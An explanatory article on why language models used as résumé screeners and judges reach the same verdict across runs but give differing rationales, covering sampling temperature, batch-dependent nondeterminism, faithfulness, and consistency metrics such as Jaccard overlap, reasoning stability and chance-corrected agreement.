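# Inconsistent Rationales from Language Models for the Same Decision

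## Model-written rationales and how one decision can have several

A language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly estimating which word should come next and adding one. Companies now use these models to screen job applicants, review contracts and check the output of other programs. They often ask for a *verdict* and a *rationale* in the same reply. The verdict is a label, a score, a pass or fail, or a choice between candidates, and the rationale is the model's justification for it in ordinary prose.

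A language model that screens the same job application twice may well reach the same decision both times but give different rationales. It might first reject the applicant for not knowing SQL, and then for having too little experience. This matters to an applicant who spends a year learning SQL because of one reply, and to any organization legally required to give reasons for its decisions.

### How a model screens an application

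In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) audited a résumé screener. Their program sends the model a system message with the employer's hiring rule and the required answer format, and a user message with the recruiter's request, the job description and the résumé. One of their 14 jobs was for a backend software engineer, who writes the code that runs on a company's servers. It required backend experience, SQL, automated testing and REST APIs, a common way for programs to exchange data over the web. The verdict could take six forms, including a bare "shortlist" or "reject", a score out of 100, and a ranking of four candidates.

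The model receives all of this as text and produces its answer one *token* (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the logits into probabilities, picks a token and appends it to the text. The process then repeats with the longer text.

The model produces both its verdict and its rationale through this loop. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on models' explanations of their own answers, stresses that the model therefore has no access to the process that produced an answer when it explains that answer. The rationale is more text, shaped by the prompt and by whatever the model has already written.

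The output format determines what a model has already written when it gives its verdict or its justification. In *The Stability Trap*, a study from the HR-software company Workday, Shergadwala (2026) had models audit other models' output and return a justification followed by a yes or no, so the justification was already in the text when the model reached its verdict. If a screener asks for the verdict first, the model writes its justification after the verdict. Some models also produce long reasoning that the user never sees. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), which tested models on European human-rights cases, the provider of the closed model billed for substantial hidden reasoning and did not return it.

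### Temperature

The step that picks a token usually involves chance, and a setting called *temperature* controls how much. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, give the formula. If token *i* has logit yᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(yᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose a model has begun a rationale with "The résumé shows no" and only three continuations are in play: "SQL" with a logit of 2, "backend" with 1 and "degree" with 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 percent. Lowering T to 0.5 sharpens them to 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 percent, and raising it to 2 flattens them to 50.6, 30.7 and 18.6. Whichever word comes up, the rest of the sentence has to fit it. A rationale that has started on the degree will go on about the degree.

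Suppose the verdict is a single token, and the logit for "reject" is 5 higher than the logit for "shortlist". At T = 1 the model picks "reject" 99.3 percent of the time, and ten runs (a *run* is one call to the model) all produce rejections more than 90 percent of the time. The rationale varies more because it is a long sequence of tokens, many of which have close competitors. The same model can therefore reach the same verdict in every run and give different reasons for it.

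At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips random sampling and takes the token with the highest logit, a method called greedy decoding. Users cannot always choose this setting. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature.

### Why runs differ at temperature zero

Providers don't promise that greedy decoding will return the same text every time, though in principle it should. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites Google's description of its outputs as "mostly" deterministic and OpenAI's advice to set a seed, the number that starts the random draws, to reduce the variation further.

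The inconsistency starts with how computers do arithmetic. They store numbers to limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering essay published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, whereas doing the subtraction first gives 0.1.

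The essay attributes the variation in language models' output to the batch, the group of users' requests that a server processes together. The number of requests in a batch determines how the software divides and orders the sums. The essay rejects the common explanation that the variation comes from the unpredictable order in which a graphics chip's parallel processors finish their work, since the same chip returns identical bits each time when it repeats the same matrix multiplication a thousand times. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that servers may even regroup requests while a reply is still in progress. A user who sends an identical prompt twice cannot control which other requests share the machine.

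The resulting differences are tiny, and they change the output only where the top two tokens are nearly tied. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared 32,640 next-token choices that Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, made when run alone with the same choices in a batch of 32. The choice changed in 62 cases, or 0.19 percent, and in all 62 the top two logits were within 0.05 of each other. Repeating the solo run gave identical results.

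A fifth of a percent adds up over a long answer. On grade-school math problems, without any remedy, 53.8 percent of answers differed in at least one token between solo and batched runs. The effect also varies oddly with length. In one test it was absent at 512 tokens for every batch size tried but present at 384 tokens for some of them, so a company could find its screener perfectly repeatable on one résumé but not on a shorter one.

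Thinking Machines Lab sent Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All thousand were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab switched to arithmetic routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of the batch, all thousand texts matched, which is strong evidence that batching caused the differences.

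How much the answer itself changes between runs depends on the task. Atil and colleagues ran five models ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks at temperature zero. On a task about humorous edits of band and film names, GPT-4o picked the same option in all ten runs for 95.2 percent of questions, but never produced the same text in all ten. On college mathematics, it picked the same option every time for only half the questions. Longer outputs were less stable in both wording and answers. These models are old now, but the mechanism persists. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a small reasoning model's accuracy under greedy decoding varied by up to 9 percent depending on the number and type of graphics chips and the batch size.

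Other changes come from the provider rather than from rounding. For example, some systems insert the current date into the prompt without showing the user. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the same questions under every date of 2024 and held everything else fixed. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions unrelated to dates differed by up to 6 points between the best and worst dates, though the gap between neighboring days will usually be smaller. In the one model where they compared sources of variation, the date mattered somewhat more than batch size, numerical precision or chip type. They also tested GPT-5.1 over a week in December 2025. Its accuracy varied by up to 4 percent from day to day, although two runs on the same day always scored the same.

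The model may also change, since providers can put a new version behind an old name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes. OpenAI provides a fingerprint field that helps customers notice such changes. *PromptResponse* (2026) describes a 2023 case in which GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84 to 51 percent between March and June.

### Ten runs on one résumé

In an invented example, a company advertises a software job that requires SQL, three years of experience and a degree in computing. One applicant's résumé describes eighteen months of web development and mentions no database work or degree. The company sends a language model the same prompt ten times, and the model rejects the applicant every time. Across its rationales, the model gives three reasons: no evidence of SQL (A), too little experience (B) and no degree (C).

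| Reasons cited | Runs |
|---|---|
| A only | 5 |
| A and B | 2 |
| B only | 2 |
| C only | 1 |

Each row is a *reason set*, the distinct reasons a rationale cites, regardless of wording. Reason A appears in seven rationales, B in four and C in one. All three reasons are true of the applicant, but no rationale cites all three.

Rationales for the same decision can differ in wording alone. "The résumé lacks SQL" and "No experience of querying databases is evident" give an applicant the same reason. Rationales can also differ because several reasons apply and each run mentions only some of them. One run might cite missing SQL and another short experience. Both would be right about the résumé, but they would lead the applicant to fix different things.

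A rationale may also cite something that played no part in the verdict. Suppose the company adds SQL and four years of experience to the résumé, still with no degree, and the model now shortlists the applicant. Then the missing degree was not enough on its own to cause a rejection, and the one rationale that cited only the degree was misleading, though accurate. The cited reason could also be false, if a run faulted the applicant for lacking a skill that the résumé lists.

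*One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) compared 60 pairs of ChatGPT replies to 20 factual questions and sorted the differences into five types, ranging from a different main answer, through different supporting details, to a paraphrase. Paraphrase was the most frequent. Readers can catch most differences between rationales and sort them this way by comparing the texts, but they can't tell from the texts whether a reason influenced the verdict.

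*Explanation multiplicity* means that one decision has several substantively different explanations. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines the term for SHAP, a method that assigns each input factor a numerical share of a prediction. In the paper's example, a model refuses a woman named Alice a loan. One run of SHAP ranks the credit amount, her existing credit lines and the loan's duration highest, while a second run on the same model and refusal ranks savings, checking account and credit history highest. The idea applies directly to written rationales.

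Hwang and colleagues distinguish explanation multiplicity from the *Rashomon effect*, in which many different models fit the same data about equally well but treat individual cases differently. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name in 2001 from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one death. The ten-run case uses one model throughout, so the variation is explanation multiplicity. If the provider had switched versions after the fifth run, the two effects would be mixed, and the company could not separate them from the outputs alone.

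### Consistency, faithfulness, plausibility and correctness

Four properties of a screener like this are easy to confuse. *Correctness* depends only on the verdict. The ten rejections are correct because the job required three things and the résumé shows none of them. But a verdict can be consistent without being correct. In the audit by Roy and colleagues, removing the evidence for three required qualifications from the backend engineer's résumé lowered MiniMax-M3's average score from 72.0 to 59.5, yet the model still shortlisted the stripped résumé every time when asked for a plain shortlist-or-reject verdict. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) tests correctness more directly, by counting how often a model picks the clearly better-qualified of two candidates. It finds that models do not always do so, and that they do worst when the résumés are similar.

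*Plausibility* is how convincing a rationale is to a human reader. Each of the ten invented rationales would satisfy a recruiter, who sees only one and can check it against the résumé. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that plausibility depends on the reader, since a specialist may spot an error in a rationale that persuades a layperson. They also cite studies in which people found models' explanations convincing even when the answer was wrong.

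*Consistency* is the degree to which rationales for one decision cite the same reasons across runs, prompts or paraphrases. It is moderate in the example, where the five runs that cite only SQL agree completely, but the one that cites the degree has no reason in common with the other nine. Ten rationales that all cited SQL would be perfectly consistent, even if the model had based its decision on the short experience.

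*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a rationale reports what actually influenced the verdict. As Herrewijnen and colleagues note, a faithful rationale can accompany a wrong verdict. For example, if a model rejects the applicant because it fails to recognize PostgreSQL as an SQL database, and gives that as its reason, the rationale is faithful even though the decision is bad.

Faithfulness can be checked by changing the input and seeing how the output changes. Roy and colleagues did this for scores. For the backend job, they estimate that removing only the SQL evidence lowered a résumé's score from GPT-OSS-120B by 19.6 points out of 100, while removing the evidence of automated testing lowered it by 3.7. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the estimated score rose by about 2 points when the testing evidence was removed. These are point estimates for a single job, and a 2-point rise could easily be noise.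 But if testing evidence has so little effect on that model's scores, a DeepSeek rationale that blamed a low score on missing tests would be wrong about the cause, even though it described the résumé accurately and seemed plausible to the recruiter.

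## Measuring whether two rationales give the same reasons

A recruiter can read two rejections and see whether they fault the applicant for the same thing, but an auditor with ten runs on each of several thousand résumés needs a program to do this. Every such program needs a rule for when two rationales count as the same, and the choice of rule can change the result a great deal.

Byun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments*, tested three such rules on texts where they knew the right answer. They made edited copies of machine-written hypotheses about unexpected biological findings, each of which traced a chain of causes from a first event to the observed result. Some copies changed only the wording or used synonyms for biological terms. Others replaced a step in the middle, and others replaced the first event, which made them different explanations by the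 study's definition.

### Word overlap and embeddings

The simplest rules count shared words, and on short rationales they can rate two different reasons as more alike than two wordings of the same reason. "The résumé lacks SQL" shares three of its four words with "The résumé lacks experience", which gives a different reason, and none with "No experience of querying databases is evident", which gives the same reason.

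Word-overlap scores tend to miss a changed reason in longer texts because most of the words stay the same. Byun and colleagues used TF-IDF, a word-overlap score that gives rare words more weight. It correctly treated every reworded copy as equivalent to the original, but it also wrongly treated every copy with a different first event as equivalent.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected human rationales for 2,205 comparisons between pairs of chatbot answers in seven languages, then scored rationales from twelve models against them. One metric, chrF++, counts shared words and strings of characters, and all twelve models scored between 23.6 and 29.0 out of 100 on it. GPT-5 scored lowest, although it was second-best at predicting which answer people preferred. Phi-4-mini, a very small model that was worst at predicting preferences, scored higher. chrF++ cannot show whether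 GPT-5 gave different reasons from the human annotators or the same reasons in different words.

Embeddings deal with the wording problem. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, a vector, so that texts with similar meanings end up pointing in similar directions. The usual comparison between two vectors *u* and *v* is their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity between two texts' embedding vectors equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and is close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. But one vector has to represent the whole text, so changing a single reason may barely move it. In the test by Byun and colleagues, the embedding rule caught only 8 percent of the copies with a different first event and none of those with a different middle step.

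In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) measured embedding similarity and reason overlap on the same runs. They gave six models 150 questions from US medical licensing exams, ten times each at temperature 0.7, and asked for an answer, the reasoning and a short list of the key clinical concepts. The average cosine similarity between two runs' reasoning ranged from 0.66 to 0.89 across models. But only about 3 to 13 percent of the concepts listed by either run appeared in both lists.

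Part of that gap comes from the subject matter, because ten explanations about the same newborn with a heart defect will resemble each other whatever they conclude from the defect. Wording may also contribute, since Bolla and colleagues describe no step for recognizing that two phrases name the same concept. If one run lists "low calcium" and another lists "hypocalcemia", the two terms would not match in a plain comparison of the lists.

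### Entailment

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Unlike similarity, implication has a direction. "The résumé shows neither SQL nor enough experience" implies "The résumé shows no SQL", but not the reverse. Two rationales give the same reasons only if each implies the other. If only one implies the other, it contains the other's reasons and adds more.

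Mikhailov and colleagues measured implication in both directions. Their *support* score is the degree to which the human rationale implies the sentences in the model's rationale, and their *coverage* score is the reverse. A third score measures contradiction. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest coverage of the twelve models, at 39.3 out of 100, but its support was only 16.8. It recovered more of the human reasoning than the other models did, but much of what it wrote had no counterpart in the human rationale. They did not validate the three scores against human judgments, so the ranking of the models is more informative than the scores themselves.

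### Reason sets and their overlap

A more direct approach is to extract the reasons from each rationale and compare the lists. A language model usually extracts the reasons, and the same model or another one then decides which of them match.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, built a pipeline of this kind to compare models' reasons with human experts' reasons. GPT-5 split each expert's rationale into separate points and dropped vague or repeated ones. Each tested model had to list its top five reasons along with its verdict. A matching model then scored every pair of reasons from 0 (no match) to 1 (full match), and software chose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total, S. If the expert gave |H| reasons, the model's result for that item is

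S / |H|

The one-to-one rule prevents one broad criticism from counting as several matches. In one case, which asked for short advertisements for a product called Tips, an expert gave four reasons for preferring the second of two answers, including that the first left out the product's name and exceeded the length limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both preferred the second answer. o3 matched three of the expert's reasons, while o3-mini matched none and praised the emoji and clear labels.

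This score penalizes only the reasons the model missed, so it suits comparison with a reference list. In the ten-run résumé case, with missing SQL (A), short experience (B) and no degree (C) as the reference list, the rationales include 0.40 of the list on average.

Two runs of the same model have no such reference, and a symmetric measure fits better. *Jaccard overlap* divides the number of reasons that two sets have in common by the number that appear in either:

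J(S, T) = |S ∩ T| / |S ∪ T|

A rationale citing only A and one citing A and B have an overlap of 1/2. For *n* runs, the usual summary is the average over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten runs make 45 pairs:

| Pairs of rationales | Number of pairs | Overlap of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same reason set | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| A against A and B | 10 | 1/2 | 5 |
| B against A and B | 4 | 1/2 | 2 |
| No reason in common | 19 | 0 | 0 |
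| All pairs | 45 | | 19 |

The mean Jaccard overlap is 19/45, or 0.42, although all ten verdicts agree.

Two rationales can overlap little and both be sound. Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, compared models' explanations of why a health claim misrepresents a scientific study with explanations from expert fact-checkers. For GPT-5, 19.0 percent of the lines of reasoning matched an expert's. They then checked the others against the cited study, which raised the share accepted as sound to about 82 percent.

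### Reasoning stability

Shergadwala, whose study of language models as auditors of HR text introduced the measure, defines *reasoning stability* as the share of runs that fall into the largest group of equivalent rationales:

R = (|C| / N) × 100

Here |C| is the size of the largest group and N is the number of runs. In the résumé case, five rationales cite only missing SQL and form the largest group, so reasoning stability is 5/10, or 50 percent.

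Software finds the groups in three steps. First, it extracts the core claim from each justification, using a different pattern for each kind of check. For a word limit, it takes the number, so "The text contains 155 words" becomes "155". For a check on specific phrases, it takes the quoted text, and for a check on tone, it removes punctuation and common filler words. Second, an embedding model turns each extracted claim into a vector. Third, the clustering algorithm DBSCAN groups claims that lie within a set distance of each other, directly or through a chain of neighbors.

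Shergadwala set that distance at 0.05, which requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. The threshold has to be this strict because embedding models place "155" and "156" very close together, and a judge that counts 155 words in one run and 156 in the next has given different evidence. But a strict threshold can also separate a reason from its own paraphrase. Suppose three of the five SQL-only rationales say "lacks SQL" and the other two say "no experience querying databases". If the program separates them, the largest group shrinks to three and reasoning stability falls to 30 percent. If a loose threshold treats "no SQL experience" and "too little experience" as the same complaint, the program merges every rationale that cites either one, and nine of the ten runs form a single group. The same ten rationales can therefore score 30, 50 or 90 percent, depending on the threshold.

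The extraction step can also lose information before clustering. Many standard lists of filler words include "no" and "not", and a program that deletes those words would reduce "shows SQL" and "does not show SQL" to nearly the same text.

The score also depends on the number of runs. The largest group always has at least one member, so the lowest possible score is 20 percent with five runs and about 1 percent with 90. On one word-count check, Shergadwala's average fell from 33 percent with five runs to 19 percent with 90, so scores from different numbers of runs aren't comparable.

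Reasoning stability depends only on the largest group, so it ignores how the remaining runs are spread. Five rationales citing A and five citing B score 50 percent, and so do five citing A and five that each cite a reason no other run cites. Mean Jaccard overlap separates these cases, at 0.44 and 0.22, as does entropy, which measures how widely the runs spread over all the groups. Reasoning stability also treats a rationale that cites A and B as entirely different from one that cites only A, while Jaccard overlap counts them as partly similar.

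Any of these measures can compare two prompts, provided the comparison allows for ordinary variation between runs. Byun and colleagues measure how often explanations differ between two versions of a system, then subtract how often they differ between runs of the same version. One of their versions added a round in which the model criticized and revised its own hypotheses. When they reran that version, between 58 and 76 percent of its hypotheses came out different, depending on the finding. With only one run of each version, much of that variation would have looked like an effect of the added round.

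### Counterfactual consistency

*Counterfactual consistency* compares a rationale with the model's answers to related questions, whereas the methods so far compare one rationale with another. *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers "yes" when asked whether sparrows can fly and explains that all birds can fly. This explanation implies that penguins can fly too, so if the model answers "no" for penguins, its explanation and its answers conflict.

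They computed the score in four steps. The tested model answered a question and explained its answer. GPT-4 then wrote follow-up questions that a reader should be able to answer from the explanation. Another language model, standing in for a human reader, predicted the tested model's answers from the explanation alone. The score was the share of follow-ups on which the tested model's actual answer matched the prediction. One model explained its answer about a fourth season of *The Flash* by claiming that TV shows are typically canceled after three seasons, and scored 0. The metric was robust to changes in how they generated the follow-ups, and it did not correlate with explanation length on any of the seven datasets where they checked. They then used it as a target for training models to explain themselves more consistently.

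For the résumé screener, a rationale that cites only missing SQL implies that the same résumé would pass with SQL added, other things being equal. If it still fails, the rationale was at best incomplete. Rationales can also be compared this way without looking at their wording, since two that imply the same verdict on every changed résumé are equivalent for the applicant's purposes.

A weakness of using a language model as a stand-in reader is that the score partly reflects the model chosen. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) had two models, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1, predict answers from the same explanations. Even for the type of explanation on which they agreed most, their predictions were identical in only 52.7 percent of cases. They agreed 77.4 percent of the time on the simpler question of whether the explanation settled the answer at all. Identical wording is a strict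 test for free-text answers, and a yes-or-no verdict would leave less room for disagreement.

### Agreement on the verdict, corrected for chance

Studies of unstable rationales usually report verdict agreement alongside, to show that the decision held still while the reasons moved. The plainest figure is Pₐ, the share of pairs of runs that give the same verdict. It can mislead when one verdict dominates, because two screeners that each reject 99 percent of applicants at random will agree about 98 percent of the time. Chance-corrected measures subtract the agreement expected from luck, Pₑ, and rescale the result so that perfect agreement equals 1:

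(Pₐ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

*Fleiss' kappa* and *Gwet's AC1* both use this formula but estimate the agreement expected by luck, Pₑ, differently. When there are two possible verdicts and π is the overall share of rejections, kappa sets Pₑ = π² + (1 − π)², the probability that two verdicts drawn at random from the pool match. AC1 assumes that raters agree by luck only when they are uncertain, and sets Pₑ = 2π(1 − π).

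The two estimates diverge sharply when nearly all verdicts are the same. Suppose a company runs its screener twice on each of 100 applicants, and the runs disagree on two of them:

| Both runs reject | Both runs shortlist | Runs disagree | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 49 | 2 | 98% | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 98 | 0 | 2 | 98% | −0.01 | 0.98 |

In the second row kappa expects 98.02 percent agreement by luck, slightly more than the screener achieved, so the score falls just below zero. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. Shergadwala's study has a striking case, a check on whether a headline began with an active verb. The verdicts agreed 99.80 percent of the time, kappa was 0.523, which the usual scale labels moderate, and AC1 was 0.996. (At that level of agreement, 0.996 is the lowest value AC1 can take. With verdicts this lopsided the formula above gives about 0.998,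 a difference that does not affect the comparison.)

*EJAI* (2026), which evaluates an AI system for environmental-justice questions about data centers, shows the same pattern with two human raters and a language model. The three rated whether the system's claims were faithful to their sources. With GPT-4o as the third rater, raw agreement was 89.5 percent and kappa was 0.25. With GPT-6 Astra, raw agreement fell to 86.3 percent but kappa rose to 0.29.

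Shergadwala treats such low kappas as statistical artifacts and prefers AC1. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict whether a verdict will be the same next time. But the low kappa in the second row of the table reflects a real disagreement, because in both cases where one run shortlisted an applicant, the other run rejected that applicant. A company that uses the screener to find rare good candidates would want to know that, and an AC1 of 0.98 doesn't show it.

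When every verdict is identical, as in the ten-run résumé case, kappa is undefined because Pₐ and Pₑ are both 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. Shergadwala treats kappa as 1 in such cases. AC1 equals 1 without any special rule.

### Checking extractors against human readers

The extractor or matching model determines what counts as the same reason, so its errors directly affect the consistency score. In the most favorable check, from *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026), a language model judged whether a human's and a model's rationales for the same failing grade agreed, and its decisions matched those of trained raters on 98.6 percent of 300 pairs. But this is raw agreement, so a program that always answered "agree" would also have scored well if nearly all 300 pairs really did agree.

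Wang and colleagues inspected 93 of GPT-5's extractions by hand and found that they faithfully reflected the original rationales. For the matching step, they compared two models and found their scores almost perfectly correlated (R² = 0.983). This is weaker evidence than the hand inspection, since two models can make the same mistakes, and errors on individual rationales can cancel out in an average.

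Ghafoor and colleagues required their extractor to copy passages word for word from the explanation, so that a reader can check each extracted reason against the source. They report strong agreement with human annotators. Three language models rated each pair of reasons from 0 to 5 for similarity of meaning. A combined rating of 3 or more counted as a match, so matched reasons can differ in some details.

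Entailment models have done less well. Mikhailov and colleagues had people read 390 model-written rationales and name the answer each one favored. The entailment model agreed with them 72 percent of the time (kappa 0.58), while two people reading the same rationales agreed with each other 92 percent of the time (kappa 0.88). Naming the favored answer should be easier than deciding whether two rationales give the same reasons, so 72 percent is not encouraging for the harder task.

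Byun and colleagues' edited copies provide a check that needs no human labels, and the results depended heavily on the instructions. When asked whether two hypotheses described the same mechanism, Claude Opus 4.6 recognized 83 percent of the copies with a replaced first event as different. It recognized 38 percent without written criteria and 96 percent with criteria that made it assess each part of the chain separately. It never mistook a paraphrase for a new explanation under any of the three prompts. Swapping the order of the two texts changed 5.6 percent of its decisions.

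If the extractor is a language model, its output also varies between runs, for the same reasons the screener's does. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), a language model labeled 200 samples of reasoning for false premises and changed 16 of the labels (8 percent) on a second pass. If an extractor misread 8 percent of rationales, each in a different way, a screener that gave the same reason every time would still score only about 92 percent for reasoning stability over ten runs and about 0.85 for mean Jaccard overlap. Auditors can estimate this effect by running the extractor several times on one unchanged rationale and measuring how much the extracted reason sets differ.

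## Different reasons for the same verdict across repeated runs

Shergadwala devised the reasoning-stability measure for an experiment on how much a model's reasons vary when its verdict stays the same. Every run used the same prompt and text, with the temperature set to zero.

### An audit repeated 90 times

The texts came from two mock human-resources applications. One turns a manager's notes on an employee into a performance review, and the other turns a worker's history and goals into a "career vision statement" with a slogan as its headline. Both prompts contain many instructions. For example, the review must be at most 200 words, quote at least two project examples word for word, and avoid absolute terms like "always" and "never". Real personnel records are confidential, so Gemini 3 Pro generated the 80 employee profiles.

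Four models both wrote and judged the texts: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Llama 3.1 405B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. Each wrote one text per profile, which made 320 across the four models, and each judged all 320 against yes-or-no questions that Gemini 3 Pro had drafted and human experts had reviewed. Each application had eight objective questions with checkable answers and seven subjective ones on matters such as tone.

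Shergadwala had each judge evaluate each text 90 times, in batches of 5, 10, 20, 25 and 30 runs. This produced 28,800 judgments per judge and 115,200 in total.

The verdicts hardly changed across runs, with agreement averaging 99.3 percent on the vision statement's objective questions and over 99.8 percent on the other three sets. The justifications varied far more on some questions than on others, as these examples show. The figures are averages over all judges and texts.

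| Question | Verdict agreement | Reasoning stability |
|---|---|---|
| Review: 200 words or fewer? | 99.6% | 19% |
| Vision statement: 500 words or fewer? | 99.99% | 30% |
| Review: at least two project examples, word for word? | 100% | 96% |
| Vision statement: exact text of the career goals? | 97.6% | 96% |
| Review: exactly two fields in the output? | 100% | 72% |
| Vision statement: action-oriented? | 100% | 35% |
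| Review: avoids absolute terms? | 100% | 47% |
| Vision statement: punchy slogan as headline? | 99.95% | 83% |

For the 200-word limit, the most common word count appeared in only about 17 of 90 justifications on average. Seven questions asked whether the text contained a particular item from the input, such as a skill or a project. Reasoning stability was above 90 percent for six of these and 88 percent for the other. For the 14 subjective questions, it ranged from 35 to 83 percent.

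Questions with more stable verdicts did not tend to have more stable reasons. The question about career goals had the least stable verdicts of all 30 questions, but its reasons were among the most stable. The question about the 500-word limit had stable verdicts but unstable reasons. An auditor who looked only at verdicts would have trusted the word-limit question more than the career-goals question.

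### Why reasons scatter on some questions

Shergadwala attributes the pattern mainly to how many pieces of evidence could support a verdict. If the question is whether a review quotes two projects from a list, only the names of those projects can support a yes, so the judge cites them every time. But many words could show that a vision statement is action-oriented, so one run might cite "transform" and another "lead". When several words are almost equally good evidence, the model's probabilities for them are probably close, and the small rounding differences between runs can then change which word it cites.

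Justifications can also vary in form. On the question about exactly two fields, Shergadwala suggests that some runs named the fields while others only confirmed that all were present. The study did not test this explanation separately.

Word counts fit the theory less well, because a text has only one correct length and so offers only one piece of sound evidence to cite. The judges' numbers vary between runs because the models cannot count words reliably. They process tokens, which do not match up exactly with words, so they estimate, and one run might give 185 words where another gives 192.

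If one rationale cites "transform" and another cites "lead", both are true as long as the statement contains both words. But if two runs count 185 and 192 words in the same text, at least one count is wrong, even though both support the correct verdict that the text is under 200 words. The study measured stability, not accuracy, so it doesn't show how many of the counts were wrong.

False word counts matter in an audit because the justification is part of the record. An auditor can see a problem when the verdict flips between runs, but if the judge always answers "Yes" with a different word count, the problem stays hidden unless someone compares the justifications.

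Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code for anything it can check, such as word limits and exact phrases, and keeping language models for tone and style. The results directly support using code, but they give less support for relying on models for tone and style, where the models' justifications varied widely. The paper's conclusion calls the judges' reasoning on subjective style criteria robust, which seems too strong for scores between 35 and 83 percent.

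### How much of the scatter is only wording

The scores for the 14 subjective questions probably overstate how much the reasons changed, because the software compares nearly the whole justification for each one rather than a number or a quotation. At its strict threshold, "the tone is encouraging and supportive" and "the review uses constructive language" would very likely count as different reasons.

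Two of the study's results suggest that this effect is large. One comes from the question about absolute terms. If a review contains no such terms, the judge can only report that they are absent, yet reasoning stability on this question was 47 percent.

The other question is whether the review is valid JSON, a standard format for structured data. A yes needs little explanation, but reasoning stability was only 69 percent in batches of five runs and rose to 88 percent when all 90 runs were pooled. The score usually falls or holds steady as runs are added. Here, the extra runs probably included intermediate phrasings that let the clustering step merge groups that differed only in style.

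Wording can't fully explain scores as low as 35 percent, though, because four objective questions scored between 72 and 95 percent under the same extraction rule. Wording affects the word-limit scores less because they compare numbers, although a justification that mentions only the limit ("under 200 words") could still be mistaken for a different word count.

The near-perfect agreement on subjective verdicts should also be interpreted with care. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three trained examiners and 26 language models grade the same answers to Thai bar-exam questions. The official grading rules did not specify how to treat a correct conclusion that left out a decisive statute. On such answers, one examiner gave 1 or 2 points out of 10, and the other two gave between 6 and 8. Twenty-two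 of the models gave scores in or near the higher range, and none reproduced the strict examiner's reading. The study measured agreement between models, whereas Shergadwala measured agreement between runs of one model, but it shows that models can agree on a question that divides qualified people.

The judges in the experiment are also old now, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 dating from 2024 and the other two from 2025. A newer model that reasons at length before answering, or that can run code, may count words correctly, which would raise the lowest scores in the study. It's less clear that newer models would cite the same evidence for tone every time. No replication on models released in 2026 appears to have been published. The study also used only one version of the judge's prompt, so it did not measure the effects of rephrasing.

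### Evidence from fact-checking, medicine, hiring and credit

Fact-checking offers a partial test of the idea that a model's reasons vary between runs when several reasons could support the same verdict. Ghafoor and colleagues gave GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-32B 84 false health claims, each with the scientific study it misrepresented, and ran every claim three times at a temperature of 0.1. All three verdicts matched for 71 to 100 percent of claims, depending on the model, prompt and evidence. They analyzed only one explanation per claim, so they did not measure whether the reasons changed between runs.

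A single verdict can have many sound reasons. In one case, a human expert rejected a claim about the drug hydroxychloroquine as a hasty generalization, a broad conclusion drawn from too little evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 made the same criticism and added that the claim left out relevant evidence. The cited study supported the added criticism too. Across all the model's rejections, 12 percent of its lines of reasoning matched an expert's, and another 75 percent passed as valid alternatives.

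Ghafoor and colleagues also found only moderate agreement between models, with kappa between 0.43 and 0.51 when they compared which fallacy two models assigned to the same claim. If a verdict has several valid grounds and each explanation mentions one or two, repeated runs could easily cite different ones. The estimate of valid alternatives is somewhat uncertain, since the same three models helped to judge which lines of reasoning were sufficient, and one author, who knew which model had written each explanation, checked them against the studies.

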